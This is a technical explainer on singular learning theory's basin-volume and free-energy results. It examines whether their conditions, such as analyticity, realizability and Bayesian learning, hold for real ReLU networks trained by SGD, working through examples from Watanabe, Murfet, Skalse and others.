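# Objections to applying singular learning theory's basin-volume claims to real deep networks

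## What does singular learning theory say about basin volume, and what does it assume?

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a mathematical theory of Bayesian statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators since the late 1990s. It covers statistical models in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions, including neural networks. Any good solution is surrounded by parameter settings that are nearly as good, and the volume they occupy shrinks as the standard for "nearly" tightens. SLT's central result, proved by Watanabe, is that with enough data and other things equal, a Bayesian learner ends up favoring the solutions around which this volume shrinks most slowly. Some researchers in deep learning and AI safety think this begins to explain which solutions neural network training finds. Their critics reply that real networks violate the conditions of the theorems.

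### Loss, posterior and degeneracy

A neural network computes a function that depends on a long list w of d adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts w to reduce the loss, which measures how badly the network's outputs fit the data. In SLT the loss is the average negative log likelihood, which is low when the model gives high probability to what occurred. Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual losses in practice, both have this form. The training loss L_n(w) is the average over the n training examples, and the population loss L(w) is the average over the distribution q that the examples come from.

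Watanabe works with the excess K(w), which is L(w) minus the lowest population loss that any weights achieve. If some weights reproduce q exactly, statisticians call the truth realizable, and K(w) is then the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the truth to the model. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero only when the two agree.

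Engineers usually train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly computes the slope of the loss on a small random batch of examples and moves the weights a little way downhill. A Bayesian learner instead starts from a prior φ(w), a density describing which weights are plausible before any data are seen, and multiplies it by the likelihood exp(−n·L_n(w)). Normalising the product gives the posterior, which is a distribution over all possible weights rather than a single network found by search.

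Classical statistics assumes a regular model, in which different parameters always give different distributions and every small change of a parameter affects the predictions. Neural networks meet neither condition. A ReLU, for example, is a common network unit that outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the weights going into it and halving the weights going out leaves the network's function unchanged. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, point out that feedforward ReLU networks have this kind of insensitivity at every nontrivial weight setting. SLT calls it degeneracy, meaning that the loss hardly changes along some directions or paths in parameter space.

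The rescaling trick is an uninteresting example of degeneracy because it is available almost everywhere. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, an interview by Filan, the mathematician Daniel Murfet says the theory is interesting because different kinds of solution have different kinds of degeneracy. A Bayesian learner must therefore trade off how closely a solution fits the data against how degenerate it is.

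### The volume law

Let V(ε) be the volume of the set of weights with K(w) < ε, the "almost optimal" ones. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, reviews the proof that, as ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1).

Here c is a positive constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, a positive rational number called the real log canonical threshold (RLCT) in algebraic geometry. The multiplicity m is a positive integer. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) apply the same law inside a small ball around a single minimum w*, measuring loss relative to its value at w*, and call the exponent the local learning coefficient (LLC).

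A model with one weight illustrates the law. If K = w², the weights with K < ε lie between −√ε and √ε, so V(ε) = 2ε^(1/2) and λ = 1/2. If K = w⁴, the well has a flatter bottom, and the same calculation gives V(ε) = 2ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. At ε = 10⁻⁴, the volume is 0.02 for the quadratic well and 0.2 for the quartic. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the volumes are 0.0002 and 0.02. The ratio of the quartic volume to the quadratic volume grows from 10 to 100, and it grows without limit as ε approaches 0.

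In a regular model, K looks like a sum of d squares near its minimum, and each square contributes 1/2, so λ = d/2 at every such minimum. In the interview with Filan, Murfet gives a degenerate example with ten weights and a loss that is a sum of eight squares. The loss doesn't change along the other two directions, so λ is 4 instead of 5. In examples like this, 2λ is the number of weights that affect the loss, but in general it need not be a whole number.

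The multiplicity m matters where valleys cross. For example, the loss K = w₁²w₂² on the square with sides from −1 to 1 is minimal along both axes, which meet at the origin. The volume of the set where K ≤ ε is 4√ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. A single valley, K = w₁² on the same square, has volume 4√ε, with the same λ but no logarithm. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the set of almost optimal weights is about ten times larger for the crossing valleys than for the single valley.

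Real loss functions are seldom simple powers, so the proof relies on resolution of singularities, a theorem Heisuke Hironaka published in 1964. For any analytic K (a function equal to its Taylor series near every point), there is a change of coordinates that turns K, piece by piece, into a single product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁)···u_d^(2k_d). This change also distorts volume by a factor that behaves like |u₁^(h₁)···u_d^(h_d)|. Each coordinate has a ratio (h_j + 1)/(2k_j), which counts as infinite when k_j = 0. The smallest ratio over all the pieces is λ, and the largest number of coordinates that tie for it within one piece is m.

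In *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, Watanabe (2012) does this for a small neural network with three parameters and K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. In one of the new coordinate systems, K becomes a²b⁴(c² + 1) and the distortion factor is |ab²|. The ratio for a is 2/2 = 1 and the ratio for b is 3/4, so λ = 3/4 with m = 1. A regular model with three parameters would have λ = 3/2.

### From volume to posterior mass

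The unnormalised posterior weight of a region B around w* is the integral of exp(−n·L_n(w))φ(w) over B. The region's free energy, F_n(B), is the negative logarithm of this weight, so lower free energy means higher posterior mass.

The volume law enters through this integral. Set aside for a moment the random difference between training loss and population loss. Up to a factor that depends only on the loss at w*, the integrand is exp(−nK), which is close to 1 where K is well below 1/n and close to 0 where K is well above it. The integral therefore behaves like V(1/n), the volume of the weights within about 1/n of the minimum, which is proportional to n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1). More data means a smaller ε. Watanabe shows that, under the conditions set out below, the randomness of the sample alters only a term that stays bounded. Taking negative logarithms gives, in the local form that Lau and colleagues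 state,

F_n(B) = n·L_n(w*) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O_p(1).

The term n·L_n(w*) measures misfit and grows in proportion to the amount of data. The term λ log n measures how precisely the parameters must be set. The larger λ is, the smaller the share of the region with loss within 1/n of the minimum. The multiplicity term makes a small reduction, since log log n is only about 2.4 at n = 50,000. The O_p(1) term is a random remainder that does not grow with n. In a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, so the formula reduces to the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), whose penalty is half the parameter count times log n.

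If two regions A and B have the same training loss at their minima and m = 1 in both, the misfit terms cancel, and the posterior odds of A over B are a constant times n^(λ_B − λ_A). With that constant equal to 1, and with λ_A = 1/4 and λ_B = 1/2 as in the quartic and quadratic wells, the odds are 10 to 1 at ten thousand examples and 100 to 1 at a hundred million. With λ_A = 100 and λ_B = 110, the factor n^(λ_B − λ_A) is about 10⁴⁷ at n = 50,000.

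When the losses differ, whether A or B holds more posterior mass depends on the amount of data. Suppose B fits better by 0.001 per example but its λ is higher by 5. The misfit terms then favour B by 0.001n, and the λ terms favour A by 5 log n. Ignoring constants, A holds more posterior mass up to about 55,000 examples, and B holds more beyond that. Murfet describes learning in singular models as a series of such jumps, from rough and degenerate solutions to more accurate and less degenerate ones.

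### Rate of shrinking and size of region

Writers on SLT often describe the result as a preference for large basins. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, says "very loosely" that regions with low λ have a larger volume, and warns that this intuition has caveats. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, explains a small λ as meaning that more nearby parameter configurations have similarly low loss.

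A lower λ does not guarantee a larger volume at every ε. Stretching the quadratic well a hundredfold gives K = w²/10,000. At ε = 10⁻⁴ this well has volume 2, ten times the 0.2 of the quartic well K = w⁴, despite its higher λ. The two volumes are equal at ε = 10⁻⁸. The quartic well is larger only below that, and at ε = 10⁻¹² it is ten times larger. For the posterior, the ranking by λ would start to hold at around a hundred million examples.

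In a reply beneath Skalse's post, Murfet describes λ as the entropy cost, per sample, of incrementally improving a parameter that is already almost true. So λ measures how quickly the acceptable volume near the minimum shrinks as the tolerance tightens, not how much volume there was to begin with. Murfet's paper with Lau and colleagues expresses the same idea in bits. Halving an already small error takes about λ more bits to specify the weights. In the paper's appendix, the logarithm of the total volume of the ball around w* appears in the free energy only as part of the constant term.

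Curvature also changes only the constant factor in the volume, not the exponent. For a loss of the form c₁w₁² + … + c_k w_k², Murfet and colleagues give the volume as proportional to ε^(k/2)/√(c₁···c_k). They reject attempts to explain generalisation by the curvature of "flat" minima because, as ε approaches zero, the number of directions that affect the loss matters more than the steepness of each.

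A good mathematical reason to prefer the rate is that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates does not change λ or m, whereas volume depends on the units used for the weights. However, the theorem ranks regions by λ only once n is large enough for λ log n to outweigh differences in the constant terms, which the theorem leaves unspecified. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) instead estimates the local volume itself, at a finite tolerance.

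### Estimating λ

Exact values of λ exist for only a few families of models, so work on real networks relies on an estimate. Lau and colleagues define it as

λ̂(w*) = nβ(E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)), with β = 1/log n.

The average E is over a tempered posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to the power β so that the data count for less. An extra Gaussian factor keeps the samples near w*. In effect, the procedure uses controlled noise to move the weights around w* and records how much the loss rises on average, which is only a little if w* is degenerate.

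The two wells show why this recovers the exponent. For K = w², the average excess loss under the tempered posterior is 1/(2nβ), which gives λ̂ = 1/2. For K = w⁴, it is 1/(4nβ), which gives λ̂ = 1/4. Both figures ignore sampling error and the Gaussian factor. Stretching the quadratic well a hundredfold leaves λ̂ at 1/2 because the samples spread out to match. The estimate therefore depends on the exponent and not on the well's size, consistent with the theory.

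The choice of β comes from Watanabe's 2012 paper, which proves that exactly one inverse temperature β between 0 and 1 makes the average of n·L_n(w) equal to the free energy, and that this β approaches 1/log n as the data grow. At β = 1/log n, the average equals n·L_n(w₀) + λ log n plus smaller terms, where w₀ is an optimal parameter. Subtracting the first term and dividing by log n gives an estimate of λ, whose error generally shrinks only like 1/√(log n).

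Lau and colleagues compute the average using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a sampling method that resembles SGD with added noise. Each step follows the gradient on a small batch, pulls the weights back towards w*, and adds Gaussian noise of equal strength in all directions. The mean loss over these steps is the estimate of E[L_n(w)].

This procedure departs from the theorem in two ways. It replaces a sharp-edged ball with a Gaussian pull, and Lau and colleagues only conjecture that the exponent stays the same for a suitable strength of pull. The theorem also requires w* to be a minimum of the population loss, but in practice w* is wherever SGD stopped on the training data. Even so, the estimates do well on deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinear units. Miki Aoyagi has derived the exact coefficients for these networks, and the estimates track them in networks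 of up to 100 million parameters, even at endpoints that SGD found. Lau and colleagues also study ResNet18, an image classifier, but its exact coefficients are not known, so they compare estimates only between training runs and do not rely on the absolute values.

### The conditions

Watanabe's 2012 paper groups most of the assumptions into four "Fundamental Conditions" and states the rest in its set-up. In the table, f(x, w) = log(p₀(x)/p(x|w)) is the log density ratio, where p₀ is the model's distribution at the best weights.

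| Condition | As Watanabe states it | Results that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Compact parameter space | The weights range over a compact subset of d-dimensional space with non-empty interior and a boundary defined by several analytic functions | Volume law, free energy, λ̂ |
| Well-behaved prior | φ is the product of a non-negative analytic function and a positive smooth one | Volume law, free energy, λ̂ |
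| Analyticity | f is an analytic function of w on an open set containing the parameter space, with a finite sixth moment over the data | Free energy, λ̂; for the volume law it is enough that K is analytic |
| Independent, identically distributed (i.i.d.) data | The n examples are independent draws from one distribution q | Free energy, λ̂ |
| One best distribution | All weights that minimise L give the same p₀, and at least one such setting lies in the interior | Free energy, λ̂ |
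| Realizability or a substitute | Near the minimum, the mean of f is at least a fixed positive multiple of the mean of f² | Free energy, λ̂ |
| Large-sample limit | n goes to infinity while the model, the truth and d stay fixed | Free energy, λ̂ |
| Bayesian learning | Weights follow the posterior, or a tempered version of it | Free energy, λ̂ |

The volume law assumes the least. It is a theorem about the geometry of one function on a bounded set and does not involve data, sample size or learning. Objections to the Bayesian picture therefore don't affect it, but it may not hold for a loss that is not analytic.

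The free energy formula requires the assumptions in every row of the table. Watanabe first proved it for realizable true distributions and in 2010 extended it to some unrealizable ones. The inequality in the sixth row, which he calls relatively finite variance, always holds if the true distribution is realizable or regular, but can fail otherwise. The local version also requires w* to be at least as degenerate as any equally good point near it, as Lau and colleagues state.

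The theorem behind λ̂ rests on the same conditions, together with the specific temperature. Anyone can compute λ̂ for any network, whether or not the conditions hold, but interpreting the result as a volume exponent depends on them.

The large-sample limit is part of the theorems' statements, not one of Watanabe's numbered conditions. In this limit, the network stays fixed while the number of examples grows without bound. Lau and colleagues describe the technical conditions as sufficient but not necessary, and say that one can relax most of them case by case. So if a network violates one of these conditions, the proof no longer applies, but the conclusion may still be true.

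### From the theorems to trained networks

None of these results is about SGD. They compare the posterior mass of regions of weight space, whereas a trained network is a single point that an optimiser reached from a random start. The theorem on generalisation doesn't describe a single trained network either. It states that the expected error of Bayesian prediction is λ/n above the best achievable loss, but Bayesian prediction averages the outputs of all weight settings in proportion to their posterior mass. Murfet and colleagues note that for a single best-fitting setting of the weights, a different constant replaces λ, and that it is generally larger in singular models.

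A further claim is that λ governs the networks people actually train. Murfet and colleagues come close to making this claim in their introduction, where they call the learning coefficient "the correct way to count the effective number of parameters" in a deep neural network. This is a fair description of what λ does in the theory's free energy formula. As a claim about deep learning practice, it assumes that the theory's conditions hold, or that breaking them does no harm, and that SGD behaves enough like a Bayesian learner. They list making the theory directly applicable to practice as future work. Lau and colleagues are even more cautious. They say that λ's role in determining what a model tends to learn has a rigorous basis only for Bayesian learning, and they suspect that it carries over to SGD.

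Murfet told Filan that theory does not yet justify applying predictions about the posterior to SGD training, and that one makes the prediction and then tests it by experiment. In a comment on Skalse's post, he listed as open questions whether the infinite-data limit is appropriate, how the posterior relates to SGD, and whether relatively finite variance holds in the settings of interest. Skalse regards SGD as empirically quite similar to Bayesian sampling and does not press the difference between them. He objects instead that low λ need not mean a simple function, and that combining an infinite-data limit with an analytic loss may give the most singular points an importance they lack in a ReLU network.

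## Do the results hold for ReLU networks, whose loss is not analytic?

The proofs of the volume law and the free energy formula require an analytic function, and a ReLU network's loss is not analytic. Skalse objects to combining an analytic loss with the infinite-data limit. The lack of analyticity alone does not worry him much, because analytic functions can approximate ReLU. Whether he is right depends on how the proofs use analyticity and what shape the loss has without it.

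### What analyticity does in the proofs

Resolution of singularities, the step that turns K into a product of even powers, works for analytic functions. Once K is a product, the integrals behind λ break up into easy one-variable integrals. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, define λ through the function ζ(s) = ∫K(w)^s dw. If K = u^(2k) and the change of coordinates distorts volume by u^h, the integral from 0 to 1 is

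∫ u^(2ks+h) du = 1/(2ks + h + 1),

which becomes infinite at s = −(h+1)/(2k). The learning coefficient λ is the distance from zero to the nearest point where this happens, hence the ratio (h+1)/(2k).

The proofs also use analyticity to control the randomness of the training data. Aoyagi (2025) writes out this step in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*. The coordinates that turn K into u^(2k) also turn the log density ratio f(x, w) into u^k times an analytic function. The excess training loss, summed over n examples, is then n·u^(2k) − √n·u^k·ξ_n(u), where ξ_n is a random function whose typical size does not grow with n. With t = √n·u^k, this is t² − t·ξ_n. The signal, t², and the noise, t·ξ_n, shrink together near the minimum, so the noise shifts the free energy by only a bounded amount. Without the shared factor u^k, the proof has no way to bound the noise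 relative to the signal.

More recent theorems make the same assumption. Muta and Imaizumi, who want to give λ a meaning outside Bayesian learning, prove that the rank of the Hessian at any local minimum (the number of directions in which the loss curves) is at most 2λ. Their proof assumes that the loss is analytic in both the data and the weights. Larsson's theorem about SGD also assumes an analytic loss.

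### The shape of a ReLU network's loss

On a single training example, the loss can have a kink wherever a change in the weights switches a unit on or off. The population loss averages over inputs, and different inputs put the kink in different places, so the average is smoother. It is natural to hope that the average is analytic, but Murfet and colleagues give a one-parameter network for which it is not. The model is ReLU(x − b), the truth is ReLU(x), and the inputs are uniform between −N and N. Up to a constant factor,

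K(b) = Nb² − ⅔b³ for 0 ≤ b ≤ N, and K(b) = Nb² − ⅓b³ for −N ≤ b ≤ 0.

The two formulas agree at b = 0 in value, slope and curvature, but the third derivative jumps from −2 to −4. The third derivative also jumps for any smooth input density, such as a bell curve, by an amount proportional to the density at the kink.

Although the kink invalidates the proof, the exponent in this example is the same as it would be for an analytic loss. Close to b = 0, both formulas are nearly Nb², so the volume of almost optimal weights shrinks like √ε and λ = 1/2.

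### Skalse's counterexample

Skalse gives a case where the conclusion fails. The two-parameter loss min(|x|, |y|) is zero along both axes, and its most singular point is the origin, where the two valleys cross. Skalse points out that a random walk on this landscape will visit the origin more often than any other single point of low loss, but will not spend most of its time near it. An analytic approximation to this loss is flatter around the origin, and he argues that this flatness creates a basin that is easy to get stuck in.

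He gives no figures, but one can calculate them on the square [−1, 1]². For min(|x|, |y|), the almost optimal set is a cross made of two strips, each of constant width 2ε. The central square where |x| and |y| are both below 0.1 contains a tenth of each strip. Its share of the almost optimal set therefore tends to 0.1 as ε goes to zero, so the volume does not concentrate at the crossing.

Now compare the analytic loss x²y², which is zero on the same two axes. With s = √ε, the central square's share is

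(1 + log(0.01/s)) / (1 + log(1/s)).

This share is about 0.42 at ε = 10⁻⁶, 0.69 at 10⁻¹² and 0.84 at 10⁻²⁴, and it tends to 1. The two losses differ in how steep their valley walls are. An analytic function that is never negative and vanishes on both axes must have x²y² as a factor, so its valleys flatten as they approach the crossing. Skalse's function has kinks along the diagonals, which allow its valleys to stay equally steep all the way to the crossing. Kinks don't always have this effect, since the loss |xy| has kinks along both axes and the share in its central square still tends to 1.

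The calculation also shows that the concentration is weak in the smooth case. The central square's share reaches 90% only at ε of about 10⁻³⁹, and 99% at about 10⁻³⁹⁹. Since ε corresponds to roughly 1/n, a trillion examples would give a share of about 69%. The concentration is weak because the crossing has the same λ as the rest of the two axes, 1/2, and differs from them only in m.

Volume concentrates faster at a crossing when λ itself is lower there. The loss x²y²(x + y)² is zero along three lines that meet at the origin, and λ is 1/3 at the origin and 1/2 elsewhere on the lines. The share of the volume outside any fixed neighbourhood of the origin falls like ε^(1/6), or by a factor of ten for every millionfold drop in ε. So even for an analytic loss, it can take far more data than anyone has for the most singular points to dominate.

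Whether ReLU networks have crossings like Skalse's is a separate question. In at least one simple case, they have the smooth kind. A single unit, a·ReLU(wx), with inputs uniform on [−1, 1], Gaussian noise and a true function of zero, has an excess loss of exactly a²w²/12. This has the same form as x²y² because the network multiplies the weights of successive layers together.

If the inputs are all positive, uniform on [0, 1], the excess loss is a²w²/6 for positive w and zero for all negative w, since the unit is then off for every input. Half of the parameter square consists of exact solutions, so the volume of almost optimal weights does not shrink to zero. The exponent is 0, which is impossible for an analytic loss unless the excess loss is zero everywhere. The kink in ReLU can therefore create much more degeneracy than the theory allows for, and can also stop the volume of almost optimal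 weights from concentrating where sets of solutions cross. Skalse's function proves that the concentration result can fail without analyticity, but it is not evidence that the losses of trained networks resemble min(|x|, |y|). Skalse concludes only that it is questionable how far the result holds in practice.

### Smooth approximations to ReLU

Defenders of SLT often reply that ReLU's kink at zero makes no practical difference. The SiLU or swish function, x/(1 + e^(−τx)), is analytic and approaches ReLU as τ grows. At τ = 100 they differ by at most 0.003. If τ is large enough, the difference is smaller than a computer's rounding error, and the posterior and the course of training should be practically the same for both.

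For a fixed amount of data, this is a good argument. If two training losses never differ by more than δ, the resulting posterior probabilities of any region differ by a factor of at most e^(2nδ). That factor is close to 1 when δ is much smaller than 1/n.

The argument does not show that the two networks have the same λ, because λ describes what happens as n grows without limit while τ stays fixed. Suppose the truth is ReLU(x) and the model is a·ReLU(wx). For positive w, only the product aw matters, so λ = 1/2. With SiLU in both the truth and the model, changing w and adjusting a to compensate alters the function slightly, so both parameters matter and λ = 1 for every finite τ. The extra curvature is proportional to 1/τ³, so at τ = 100 it takes millions of examples to detect. With fewer examples, the SiLU posterior behaves as if λ were 1/2, so the theoretically correct value of 1 is misleading.

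Smoothing Skalse's crossing has a similar result. The function x²y²/(x² + y² + 10⁻⁴) is analytic, so the theorem applies to it. Except very close to the origin, it stays within about a factor of two of min(x², y²), which has the same kinked valleys as his example. The central square's share of the almost optimal set tends to 1 as ε shrinks, but it is only 0.11 at ε = 10⁻⁶, 0.14 at 10⁻¹² and 0.19 at 10⁻²⁴, and it doesn't reach one half until ε is around 10⁻¹⁴³. At any realistic sample size, the posterior therefore still behaves like that of the kinked loss. Skalse is right that approximation is harmless on its own but can mislead when combined with the infinite-data limit.

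This objection does not apply to networks built with SiLU units. Murfet and colleagues note that SiLU performs competitively on standard benchmarks, and conclude that the kink in ReLU is probably not fundamental to how well networks learn.

### Values of λ for ReLU networks

The volume law is the easiest result to extend to ReLU itself, without the smooth approximation. Suppose that K is made up of finitely many polynomials, like the two cubics above, each on a region bounded by polynomial equations. The volume law then applies on each region separately, and the region where the volume shrinks most slowly determines the total. Laws of this kind also hold for subanalytic functions, a much wider class that includes min(|x|, |y|). In Skalse's example the volume is close to 8ε, so the volume law holds with λ = 1 and m = 1, even though the origin does not dominate.

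Aoyagi gives a formula for λ in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. She divides the input space into regions according to which units are on. Within each region the network is linear in its inputs, so she can use the values already known for linear networks. She removes the units that are never on and adds the coefficients of groups of the remaining units to get λ for the whole network. With two inputs and one output, a unit in a group of its own contributes 3/2, because it has four parameters and the rescaling symmetry makes one of them redundant.

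The boundaries between Aoyagi's regions move when the weights change. In the one-parameter example above, the strip of inputs that the moving boundary sweeps across adds only a cubic term to the loss, which is too small to affect λ. A proof for deeper networks would have to bound the effect of such strips in every layer, but Aoyagi's formula covers only one hidden layer. She also takes the free energy formula from Watanabe's analytic theory, so she gives a value of λ for ReLU but does not newly prove that λ governs the posterior.

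Murfet and colleagues compared ReLU with SiLU, though they acknowledged that "strictly speaking" one should not speak of the λ of a ReLU network. Their model had two inputs, five hidden units and 21 parameters. The true network had three, four or five units arranged symmetrically, and adding units made it more complicated relative to the model. They drew 1,000 examples, sampled the tempered posterior at several temperatures and estimated λ from how fast the average loss rose with temperature. The estimates for three, four and five units were 0.526, 0.540 and 0.555 with ReLU, and 0.522, 0.539 and 0.556 with SiLU at τ = 100. The loss rose almost linearly with temperature for both activation functions, as the theory predicts.

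The two kinds of network clearly behave alike in this experiment, but it is less clear that the estimates measure λ. In the five-unit case, Murfet and colleagues calculate that λ would be 8 if K were quadratic across the set of exact solutions. Their estimate is much lower, so they conclude that K is not quadratic there. Aoyagi's later formula suggests otherwise, because it also gives 8 if the five units, which switch on along five different lines, count as separate groups. The units then contribute 5 × 3/2 = 7.5, and the constant added to the output contributes 1/2.

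The estimates are more likely low because the sampling was too coarse. The temperatures centred on β of about 0.1, so with 1,000 examples the sampler could barely distinguish weights whose losses differed by less than 1/(nβ), or about 0.01. We would expect an estimate near 1/2 if the data effectively fixed only one parameter, such as the output constant. The estimates also rise by only about 0.03 from three units to five, and most have standard deviations of around 0.02. The experiment supports the claim that SiLU can stand in for ReLU at this sample size, but it does not confirm a value of λ for either.

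### Free energy bounds for deep ReLU networks

Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, accept that standard SLT cannot handle ReLU and prove a bound by other means. They assume that the truth is itself a ReLU network, and that the model is at least as deep and as wide. Their theorem says that the average free energy satisfies

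E[F_n] ≤ nS + λ_ReLU·log n + C,

where S is the entropy of the truth, meaning the loss of a perfect model. For bounded inputs, λ_ReLU is half the number of parameters in the true network. If the truth has two inputs, five hidden units and one output, that is 21/2 = 10.5, however many spare units and layers the model has.

Nagayasu and Watanabe prove the bound without using resolution of singularities. The free energy is minus the logarithm of an integral over all weights, so integrating over a smaller set can only raise it. They choose a set whose volume is easy to calculate. In this set, the weights that reproduce the true network must lie within about 1/√n of their correct values, while the spare weights can vary over ranges that don't shrink with n. Negative incoming weights and biases keep spare units switched off, and positive ones make spare layers act linearly, so that the last layer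 can undo their effect. ReLU never magnifies a difference between two inputs, so every network in the set has an excess loss of at most a constant divided by n. The volume of the set shrinks like n^(−λ_ReLU), which gives the upper bound on the free energy.

This rigorous result for deep ReLU networks shows that the penalty for complexity need not grow with the size of the model. The kink helps here because it lets spare units switch off completely. The bound also limits the prediction errors of a Bayesian learner. The expected errors, summed over all sample sizes below n, equal E[F_n] − nS, so their total is at most λ_ReLU·log n + C. Nagayasu and Watanabe have to assume that the error follows a regular asymptotic formula to conclude that it is at most about λ_ReLU/n at a particular sample size n.

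The bound isn't enough to determine which of two solutions has more posterior mass. Showing that region A has more than region B requires an upper bound on the free energy of A and a lower bound on the free energy of B. Nagayasu and Watanabe give only an upper bound, and it applies to the whole weight space. Their method doesn't produce the missing lower bound because it handles the randomness of the data with an inequality that works in only one direction. Anyone who ranks solutions of a deep ReLU network by λ̂ is therefore assuming that the two-sided, local free energy formula still holds without analyticity.

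## What happens when no setting of the weights matches the truth exactly?

Watanabe's theory is simplest when the truth is realizable, meaning that some weights reproduce q exactly. Lau and colleagues ensured this in their tests on deep linear networks by generating the training labels with a target network of the same kind. The close match they found between λ̂ and the exact coefficients is therefore evidence only about the realizable case.

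For text and images, almost certainly no setting of the weights matches the true distribution exactly. A network with d weights can express at most a d-dimensional family of distributions, and the space of possible distributions over sentences or photographs has vastly more dimensions. There is no reason to expect the true distribution to belong to that family.

In image classification, if every image has exactly one correct label, the true probability of that label is 1. Networks usually produce probabilities with a softmax function, which gives exactly 1 only for infinite scores, so no finite weights match the truth exactly. If the network gets every label right, larger weights always lower the loss, so the best setting within a bounded region lies on its boundary. This violates another of Watanabe's conditions, that a best setting lies in the interior.

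Murfet and colleagues say that real-world distributions are unrealizable and list this as an open problem. The volume law does not depend on realizability, so the doubt is about the step from volume to posterior mass.

### Conditions that can replace realizability

Two of the conditions listed earlier take the place of realizability. The first, essential uniqueness, requires any two optimal settings w₁ and w₂ to give the same distribution p₀, so that p(x|w₁) = p(x|w₂) for almost every x. The second, relatively finite variance, requires a constant c > 0 such that, near the minimum, the log density ratio f = log(p₀/p) satisfies

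E[f(x, w)] ≥ c·E[f(x, w)²].

The left side is K(w). Over n examples, the excess training loss of w has mean nK and a standard deviation of at most √(n·E[f²]). The condition limits this to √(nK/c). The weights that matter most to the posterior have nK of about 1, so the standard deviation of their excess loss is at most about 1/√c.

The second condition always holds when the truth is realizable. If q = p₀, the average of e^(−f) is the integral of p(x|w), which is 1, so E[f] equals E[f + e^(−f) − 1]. The expression in brackets is about f²/2 when f is small. If q differs from p₀, the average of e^(−f) need not be 1, and this argument no longer applies.

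*Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory* (Watanabe, 2010) gives a version that is easier to interpret. Watanabe calls a problem renormalizable if, near the minimum, the excess loss is at least a fixed multiple of the KL divergence from p₀ to the model. This condition allows the weights to vary as long as the function stays the same, because both quantities are then zero, but it rules out weights that change the function noticeably while barely raising the loss. When it holds, the free energy formula and the λ/n law for Bayesian prediction still hold even if no weights match the truth exactly.

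Writers disagree about how demanding the assumption of relatively finite variance is. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it "a mild variance bound", whereas Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable it is for real data. *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (2025) reserves the term "singular model" for non-regular models that have relatively finite variance. Under that definition, degenerate weights alone do not make a network singular.

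The problem also arises in synthetic experiments. The local free energy formula requires relatively finite variance inside the ball around w*. If w* is a rough solution whose loss is above the minimum, no weights in the ball match the truth, even if weights elsewhere do. Murfet's account of learning as a series of jumps therefore depends on the weaker conditions even when the truth is realizable.

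Watanabe's 2010 paper includes an example that fails these conditions. The true distribution is a round Gaussian in the plane, centred at the origin. The model is the same Gaussian with its centre at (a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1)), with a as the only parameter. The centre's squared distance from the origin is a⁴ + 1, so the best setting is a = 0 and the excess loss is a⁴/2. But for small a the centre moves sideways by about a, almost along a circle around the origin, so the KL divergence from the best distribution is about a²/2. The excess loss is about a² times the divergence, so no fixed multiple of the excess loss bounds the divergence near a = 0.

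In the training data, the signal against a wrong value of a is na⁴/2, while the noise is about a√n. They balance when a is around n^(−1/6), where both are of order n^(1/3). To leading order, the average correction to the free energy is about −0.5·n^(1/3), or about −50 nats at a million examples (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm). The volume exponent λ is 1/4, so λ log n is only 3.5 nats. λ therefore has little to do with the free energy here, even though the volume law holds.

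### Different functions with the same loss

In the realizable case, all exact solutions compute the same distribution, so they have the same loss on any training set. They can differ only in λ, m and the constant terms. Without realizability, two regions A and B can contain different functions with equal population loss. Their training losses will still differ by chance. If the difference in loss on a single example has standard deviation σ, the difference in total training loss over n examples has standard deviation σ√n.

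Suppose σ = 0.1, so that the two functions typically differ by about 10% in the probability they assign to the observed outcome. With n = 10⁶, the random difference is typically about 100 nats. If λ is lower by 5 in region A, degeneracy gives that region an advantage of 5·log(10⁶), or about 69 nats. Ignoring constant terms, region B will still have more posterior mass in about a quarter of training sets, because it happens to fit those samples better.

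More data makes λ less decisive in this situation. With ten thousand examples, the random difference is about 10 nats and A's advantage from λ is 46, so A nearly always holds more mass. With a hundred million, the random difference is about 1,000 nats and the advantage is 92, so B holds more mass in about 46% of training sets.

*Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (Nagayasu and Watanabe, 2020) proves a general result of this kind. Relatively finite variance must fail when two optimal distributions differ, because the mean of their log ratio is zero while the mean of its square is not. For finitely many optimal distributions, each satisfying the condition in its own region, the average free energy has an extra term of −μ√n. With two optima, μ = σ/√(2π), which comes to about 40 nats in the example above. The coefficient of log n becomes an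 average of the regions' λ values, weighted by the chance that each region fits the data best. In the limit, λ determines which region has the lower free energy only if their training losses tie.

The example is a single sigmoid unit, whose output can rise or fall with the input but not both. The true function rises, stays flat and then falls. One optimum fits the rising side, and its mirror image fits the falling side. In simulations with 100 to 600 examples, the average free energy differed from the predicted curve by a roughly constant amount. This confirms the √n term, but because both optima have λ = 1, the simulations do not show how that term compares with the effect of a difference in λ.

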